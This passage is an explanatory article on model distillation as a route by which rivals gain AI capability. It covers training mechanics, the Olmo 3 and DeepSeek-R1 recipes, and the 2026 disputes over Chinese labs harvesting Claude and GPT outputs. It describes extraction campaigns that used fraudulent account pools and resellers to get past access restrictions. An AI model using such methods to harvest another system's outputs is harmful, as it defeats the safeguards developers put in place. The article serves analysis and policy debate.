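# Distillation of demonstrated AI capabilities by rivals with access to model outputs

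## Why showing a rival an AI's strength can also train the rival's AI

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with models they own, mostly to get a small model that behaves much like a large one but is cheaper to run. It becomes a strategic problem when the two models belong to rivals, because a rival that sees enough of the stronger model's outputs can try it without stealing anything.

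The owner of an AI sometimes has good reason to let a rival query it. Suppose two states or laboratories are competing over advanced AI and one has pulled ahead. It would like the other side to know this, perhaps to get better terms in a negotiation or to discourage a rash move. But the other side knows that claims of strength are easy to make. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995, in explaining war, that states have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI, though Delaney thinks the difficulty of making binding agreements is the greater danger then. So the rival won't take the owner's word, and asks to test the model with its own questions.

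Here, a demonstration is any occasion on which an AI system's owner, the demonstrator, lets a rival query the system, watch it work or see its results. The demonstration format is what the rival gets to see, which can range from the model's internal probabilities to a bare pass or fail. The rival's questions, paired with the model's answers, are also training data, and in 2026 American developers accused Chinese laboratories of collecting millions of such pairs.

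### Arrow's paradox, and where AI departs from it

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described an older form of this problem in economics. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this with an inventor who discloses a part of her invention worth *d* to an investor. The investor ends up with *d* − *P* if he pays a price *P*, and with *d* if he uses what he has seen without paying, so he is better off not paying at any positive price. An inventor who expects this discloses nothing and gets only what she can make from the invention alone. The paper's historical example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, showed his chronometer to claim the reward,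 and then waited about forty years for the money.

Demonstrating an AI system is similar, with one large difference. Harrison's judges had the design itself once he revealed it, but a rival who questions an AI system sees only its outputs. The parameters (the billions of numbers that produce the answers) stay on the owner's servers. The size of *d* in the model above therefore isn't obvious. It could be close to zero or a good part of what makes the system valuable, depending on what the rival can do with the outputs.

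In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a different model could have the same knowledge. They preferred a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. If that is right, each answered question is a small piece of the model's knowledge, which another model with different parameters could learn.

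### How distillation works

The model that supplies the outputs is usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses these terms.

The rival first assembles prompts in the area it cares about, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher, stores the responses, and discards the bad ones where it can check them automatically. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of how the Allen Institute for AI built an open family of models, describes doing this for one set of Python problems. The team collected up to 16 responses per prompt from a teacher and kept those that passed a set of tests.

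Then comes supervised fine-tuning. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program feeds the student a prompt *x* and the first few tokens of the teacher's response, looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote next, and computes a loss. For a response *y* of *N* tokens the average loss is

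$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the student's parameters. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Once the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is down to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. A response of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand of these corrections. Nothing in the procedure requires the teacher's parameters, or any help from the teacher's owner beyond the answers.

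Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including the ones for answers the teacher did not give. In their example, an image classifier hardly ever mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot. The relative probabilities of these wrong answers contain a lot of information about how the classifier generalises.

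The same holds for text. Suppose the teacher continues "The sum of two odd numbers is" with "even". The last two columns below give the direction and size of the push on the student's score for each token, before the program scales the push down to a small step.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the text alone | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
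| even | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| always | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| an | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| all others together | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Training on the text alone pushes the student away from "always", a good continuation, because the teacher happened not to write it this time. The teacher's full probabilities correct this immediately. A rival without them could get the same push on average by asking the same question many times, so the probabilities mainly reduce the number of outputs it needs. Hinton and colleagues similarly observe that such "soft targets" give more information per example and less noise.

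Their experiments with handwritten digits give an idea of how much can transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. (The comparison is a bit generous, since the 146-error network had none of the usual protections against overfitting.) More surprisingly, when they removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer, the small network still got 98.6% of the 3s in the test right after they adjusted a single number, its overall bias toward answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

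Rivals normally cannot distill a model in the technical sense, which means matching the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* distinguishes this from today's colloquial sense, training on a stronger model's outputs, and points out that commercial interfaces do not expose what the technical version needs. Developers still use the technical version on their own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then merging more than ten of them into one student by matching probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek's engineers tried to avoid estimating from single tokens, which needs less computation but made training noisy and often unstable. They also had the teachers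 score text that the student had written, which requires access that a demonstrator has no reason to grant.

### Reasoning traces and the stages of training

Many current models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Most providers now hide this trace and show the user a short reasoning summary instead. The trace gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which provides only a few tokens for fine-tuning, whereas the trace may run to thousands of tokens and includes the steps that led to the answer.

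Models come to write useful traces partly through a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the outcome (by comparing the answer with a known one, or by running tests on code), and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right],$$

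the average reward *R* over responses *y* that the model π itself produces. A common method scores each attempt against others at the same problem, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and success earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt has the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. In the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

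Both kinds of training have their place in a longer sequence. For Olmo 3 it ran as follows.

| Stage | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text crawled from the web |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, with some reasoning traces |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, to handle long documents |
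| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.27 million example responses with reasoning traces |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse response |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts, which the model answered itself for a reward |

Distillation happens mostly during fine-tuning. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of those 2.27 million traces. Anyone can download the parameters of either model, and both show their reasoning in full, so distillation was about as easy for Ettinger and colleagues as it can be for a student's developer. They still had to build the student first. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days were spent on the stages before fine-tuning.

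Imitation supplied most of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model's final mathematics score, and a smaller share of its final score for following precise instructions. On AIME 2025, a hard American school mathematics contest, the model scored 57.6 after supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage), 62.7 after preference tuning and 64.6 at the end of training. On the instruction-following test, it scored 30.0, 28.3 and 41.6 at the same points.

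A student model that no longer improves by copying a stronger model's outputs may still improve when trained on them in another way. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their student model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, another strong open-weight model, it got worse. But the same traces were useful when they paired each one with a trace from a much weaker model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two.

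The rival has to do the reinforcement stage itself, because the attempts must come from the student. Interconnects notes that generating them takes most of the compute. Teacher traces can still help with this stage, however. If a student never solves a certain kind of problem, reinforcement learning has no success to build on, and a modest number of traces might be enough to produce the first few successes.

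### Four things a rival might gain

"Leaking capability" can mean several things, and they travel by different routes.

If a rival gets a model's weights (its parameters), it has the model and can run it or train it further. This is a matter of theft and computer security, and an ordinary demonstration does not reveal the weights.

A rival might get the method, including the training recipe, data, and engineering tricks. Methods leak through publications and through people who change jobs, a route that Arrow mentioned. Olmo 3 and *DeepSeek-V4* deliberately disclose much of their method.

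A rival might gain the model's ability to do a kind of task on new problems. Distillation transfers this ability to the extent it succeeds, and it is what Hinton and colleagues meant by a mapping from inputs to outputs. The rival does not need to know how the original model acquired it.

The rival might also learn that the feat is possible, which Arrow thought was worth paying to know. In his example, a metal turns out to resist high heat. An inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is using the discovery, even if he never touches the original metal.

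OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers heard a rumour on September 1, 2026 that two of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on the ones still open, and about 88 hours later it had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. "We were curious if ours could do it too", said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour was inaccurate and traced back to work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says it also started because its own model had suddenly improved, so the rumour was not the only reason.

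The dispute that followed shows how hard it can be to tell the routes apart afterwards. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned of from his and Alpöge's work, which would be a leak of method. OpenAI replied that it had seen none of the work before its release and that the proofs differ, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That would be closer to a leak of skill, though from customer to provider, which is unusual. A good part of the method was also already public. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

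Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, isolates the effect of such news in a formal model. A laboratory publishes a warning that certifies a danger but gives no technical detail or performance figures. The warning still makes a rival think the laboratory is more likely to be advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth +4 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and −6 if it is not, so the rival gains on average by speeding up if it puts the chance above 60%. With no news, the rival keeps to its planned pace. A warning from a randomly chosen laboratory with a real danger to report would put the chance at 70%, enough for the rival to speed up. The numbers are assumptions, and Ding grants that public records cannot settle whether Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model in April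 2026 changed OpenAI's schedule. Such news can also discourage a rival from trying to catch up if the lead looks impossible to close.

For a demonstrator, though, this last kind of knowledge is hardly a leak. The purpose of a demonstration is to convince the rival that the system can do the thing, so any stimulus this gives to the rival's own efforts is unavoidable. The demonstrator would like to keep the skill itself from the rival.

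### A skill and its products

A skill is also different from the things it produces. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and kept the model internal. Anyone can now use the theorem, but that doesn't give them the ability to find the next one. Some 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to produce the proof, and the finished text records the result but little of the search.

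The separation is not perfect. Arrow observed that information is an input to invention as well as its product, and OpenAI's own effort is an example. Its agents first settled a version of the problem without viscosity, and the researchers then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. A published proof could help a rival's model in the same way, but the agents that OpenAI helped were already good enough to use the solution they were given.

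The risk of training a rival's AI also depends on how many outputs the rival sees. One proof provides a single question-and-answer pair, while the fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 used more than two million. Somewhere between those numbers, there are enough outputs to pass on the skill. A sceptical rival has good reason to ask for more, because a single impressive result could be luck or the hidden work of human experts. The rival will therefore want many varied tasks that it chooses itself and that are hard to prepare for. Those tasks, together with the AI's answers, also make a good training set.

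## The view that model outputs hand over much of the capability

The developers whose models rivals query most warn that outputs transfer much of a model's capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a competitor can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and for a fraction of the money, that developing them would take. It also claimed that recent advances at Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". OpenAI and the US government have made similar arguments, and in September 2026 three US security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy.

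The accusers claim that Chinese companies secretly collected millions of outputs and that those outputs transferred much of the capability. They have published a good deal about the collection but rather little about how much capability it transferred.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising concerns in private shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the US House select committee on China on February 12, 2026, it complained that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American laboratories had built. As evidence, it cited accounts that it associated with DeepSeek employees. According to Just Security's summary of the memo, those employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvest outputs systematically. Google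 also disclosed a much smaller campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic followed with a more detailed disclosure on February 23. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
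| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that pointed to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, coordinating the use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's product roadmap |

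"Agentic" work means carrying out a long task in several steps, usually with software tools, instead of answering a single question. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers, who ran large pools of false accounts and mixed the laboratories' traffic with ordinary customers' requests. It says it is highly confident in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic described its records but did not publish them, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

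DeepSeek, the company most people associate with distillation, ran by far the smallest of the three campaigns. Its 150,000 exchanges are about a fifteenth of the number of example responses in Olmo 3's fine-tuning stage. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are nearly six times the Olmo 3 figure, though this somewhat overstates how much MiniMax collected, because one agentic coding task can take dozens of exchanges.

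Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This may be the best single piece of evidence that the outputs were very valuable to the people collecting them. If MiniMax had wanted only generic training text, the older model would have done just as well. It evidently expected that outputs from a stronger model would help it train a better one. But Anthropic did not report how much MiniMax's model improved as a result.

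Anthropic alleged a larger case in a June 10 letter to the two senators who lead the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. The operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a news report of the letter carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. The operators sought Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic warned that such campaigns would help China reach the level of its Mythos Preview model sooner. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

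Nearly all of these campaigns involve coding and agentic work, the same skills an AI developer uses to build its next model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If so, a partial transfer could matter more than its size suggests, because the rival would use what it gained to develop further models.

### Why a rival would also want grades and tasks

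In some requests, DeepSeek's operators had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. These requests do not look like copying, but a Reuters report on the OpenAI memo, published in The News, describes distillation in general as having a stronger model evaluate a newer model's answers.

Grades are valuable for the reinforcement stage, where each of the student's attempts needs a reward. A strong model can judge a legal memo, while a simple program can only check things like mathematical answers. Suppose the student writes four memos and the teacher gives them 3, 5, 5 and 7 points out of ten. The usual scaling subtracts the mean (5) and divides by the standard deviation (about 1.41), which gives the weakest memo −1.41, the middle two 0 and the best +1.41. Training then makes memos like the best one more likely. The teacher has written only four numbers,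 but they grade the student's own work, including mistakes that the teacher's sample answers would never correct because the teacher would never make them. With enough such grades, the rival can also train a separate grading model, after which it no longer needs the teacher's grades.

A rival can also collect tasks. Anthropic describes campaigns that aim to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Good tasks are hard to come by because the student has to succeed at them sometimes but not always, and each task needs a reliable check. A strong model can write a programming problem along with the tests that a solution must pass. Ettinger and colleagues used about 100,000 prompts for the whole reinforcement stage of Olmo 3, so tens of thousands of tasks would be a substantial supply. The rival can also reuse them for every later model, even after the teacher's owner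 has closed the accounts.

A demonstrator therefore has to worry about more than its model's answers to hard questions. A rival could reasonably ask to have the model mark a stack of essays as a test of its judgement. The rival's own student model might have written those essays, and the marks could then be used to train it.

### The US government's case

The US government's claims grew stronger during 2026. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Defense One (2026) reported that he cited information held by the government and named no companies. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He complained that they appear comparable on select benchmarks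 at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, and that their makers can strip out the safeguards in the process. His concession is compatible with the view that outputs hand over much of the capability, but it rules out the simplest version of that view, in which distillation yields a copy as good as the original.

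The State Department was more specific. The day after the memo, it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had named. In July Kratsios himself accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him on the difference between legitimate distillation, which makes smaller, more efficient models, and "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology. The technique is the same in both cases, and he objects to how the companies got the outputs and what they wanted them for.

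The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the fullest statement of this view on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". They also listed the American models that each company had used.

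| Company | Period | American models used | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | R1 and V3: legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
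| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models and three Gemini models | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five in the GPT-5 series | Step 4: coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

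The details for Z.AI are also in Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

The agencies' advisory adds to the developers' own accounts by covering two companies, StepFun and Z.AI, that Anthropic had not named in February or June, and by attributing specific Chinese models to specific American ones. But the agencies also relied in part on what the industry had already disclosed. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, for example, that the advisory includes MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model. It also observes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. That statement is an inference, and it claims only that the government knew about the campaigns, not that it directed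 them.

The list for DeepSeek includes two models released too late to have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies say DeepSeek used the twelve models up to mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Perhaps the agencies were counting the later updates that DeepSeek published under the names R1 and V3. That would make the list plausible, but little of it would then help explain the original R1, the release that drew so much attention. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model to which people usually compared R1, is not on the list. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and train on.

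The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development. But companies can work hard to collect outputs that supply only a small part of a model. Ten billion tokens, for instance, would be less than 0.2% of the tokens Olmo 3 was pretrained on. Token share is not a good measure of importance either, since the comparatively tiny fine-tuning stage supplied most of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model's mathematics score. Showing that distillation is the core would require comparing the Chinese models with versions trained without it, and the agencies report no such comparison.

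### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies also say that the $5.6 million training cost for V3, the figure that made DeepSeek famous, is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

The $5.6 million figure was not the full cost of developing DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million processor-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report on V3 that it had excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that readers were mistaken to take $5.6 million for the price of a frontier model, but this would be true even if DeepSeek had never sent a query to an American model.

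Buying the outputs would probably not have changed the $5.6 million figure by much. If a developer charges $15 per million tokens of output, ten billion tokens cost $150,000, or less than 3% of that figure. The missing cost is large only if it includes what American companies spent building the models that produced the data. That is a real argument about free-riding, which OpenAI made in February, but it depends on how much American outputs contributed to V3, and the agencies don't estimate that. V3 dates from December 2024, before most of the twelve models on DeepSeek's list existed.

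### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials have denied the accusations and defended the practice, often in the same statement. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

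The commerce ministry has argued in more detail. Its first reply, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, came on July 27, after American officials had threatened sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives as background that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16. The ministry objected that Chinese models come out very soon after the American models they supposedly derive from, and that some Chinese models lead in certain capabilities, such as front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see).

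The release dates don't rule out distillation, because two or three months would be enough time for a company that already has a pretrained model to add a new teacher's outputs. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days, only about nine of them after fine-tuning began, and the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described lasted 45 days. The short gap between releases does suggest that Moonshot and the others had strong models before they collected anything from the newest American ones. The point about leading in some capabilities is stronger, since a student that only imitates one teacher has no obvious way to overtake it. But the student may have had several teachers, or improved further through reinforcement learning.

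China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied to the advisory on September 9, saying the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It accused certain American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, including broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too.

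That last part is true, at least of American developers in general. Olmo 3, an American model, learned mostly from the traces of DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had published those models under licences that permit this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Still, American developers are not in a perfect position to complain about unauthorised training data, since several of them face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the material they trained on, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

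*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, made the simpler objection that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies gave many details, but readers could check hardly any of them.

The two governments are closer on the technical question than their language suggests. The commerce ministry describes distillation as a way to "help models learn more efficiently" and lists narrower development gaps among its benefits, so it cannot easily claim that outputs transfer nothing.

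### What Chinese documents and insiders add

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from companies and governments with a stake in the dispute. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them, arguing that Chinese progress does not show the controls have failed if it rests on American outputs. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for a November 2026 article, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

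Some of the papers describe the practice openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

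A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can have an American model answer a difficult question once, keep the answer if it is good, and train on it repeatedly. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies included support for distillation in a policy package on AI in manufacturing, though Reuters found no official written instruction for companies to distil American models.

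These records make it hard to deny that Chinese developers train on American outputs, and they don't depend on Anthropic's metadata or on American intelligence. But the conduct they document is milder than what the accusations describe. The projects are small or specialised, and the researchers published them under their own names. The records don't cover false accounts or how the companies trained their flagship models. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reuters also writes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

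The same article gives the first account of talks in Chengdu in July, where US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators and warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official familiar with the exchange. It said it was open to acting where there was theft but made no concrete commitments.

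That official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a way to measure how much each factor contributed.

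Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in spring 2026 in support of sanctions, concedes that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory, and that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies that the distillation campaigns targeted. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the government to identify the companies responsible and catalogue their methods. The article's author hopes the resulting reports would also establish what part distillation plays in development at each laboratory.

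## The view that model outputs give a rival only a head start

Some people who train language models think the accusers exaggerate. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued this most fully, in articles from February, May and August 2026. He accepts that Chinese laboratories train on American outputs and that it helps them, but he thinks the outputs mainly get the later stages of training started. He argues that most of a current model's strength comes afterwards, from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts.

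### An early disappointment with imitation

This view goes back to 2023, when developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT and reported near parity with it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training three base models, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. They didn't have to query ChatGPT for their main dataset because users had already posted tens of thousands of conversations online.

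The imitation models learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, and crowd workers often missed that the content was wrong. The workers, who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT output didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

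Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Models trained on these pairs quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. So even in 2023, a copier that wanted only one skill could learn a lot from a few thousand outputs.

The negative result is also a poor guide to what a well-funded rival could do in 2026. The largest base model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, and Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to be useful to someone with a strong enough base model. ChatGPT's answers at the time also lacked long reasoning traces. A trace shows a procedure (try something, check it, go back if it fails) that a student model can apply to other problems using knowledge it already has, whereas an answer to a factual question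 mostly teaches that one fact.

Reasoning traces became easy to get in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which shows its full reasoning. Developers no longer had to extract traces from an American company's model.

### R1-Zero, a model without a teacher

DeepSeek also showed that a laboratory can do without a teacher's traces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a companion model, R1-Zero. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but did not tell it how to reason. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format. With 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, the model learned from more than five million of its own attempts.

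DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Olmo 3's developers used the 2025 contest. As training went on, the model's attempts grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues estimate that renting processors for the run cost about $202,000.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. Its training method also needed a strong base model. Early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and even with a 32-billion-parameter model, training on R1's reasoning traces worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A laboratory that can't pretrain a large model would therefore need a teacher model much more than DeepSeek did.

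### Where a teacher's outputs enter the recipe

For R1 itself, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table lists the training steps in order and marks where a rival could use a stronger model's outputs.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | What a teacher could supply | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books | Answers already posted on the web | 15.6% |
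| "Cold start" fine-tuning | Trained on thousands of readable reasoning traces | The traces | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers | Problems and tests, but not the attempts | 74.0% |
| Second fine-tuning | Trained on about 600,000 of the model's own correct traces and 200,000 other examples | Some of the examples | 78.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | Rewarded further attempts, partly with models that judge helpfulness and safety | Grades, or training data for the judging models | 79.8% |

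These scores don't fit well with the claim that most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. About two thirds of the improvement in mathematics came with the cold start, which used only a few thousand examples. But the later stages mattered much more in practical programming. On Aider, a code-editing test, the model scored 6.7% after the cold start and 53.3% at the end.

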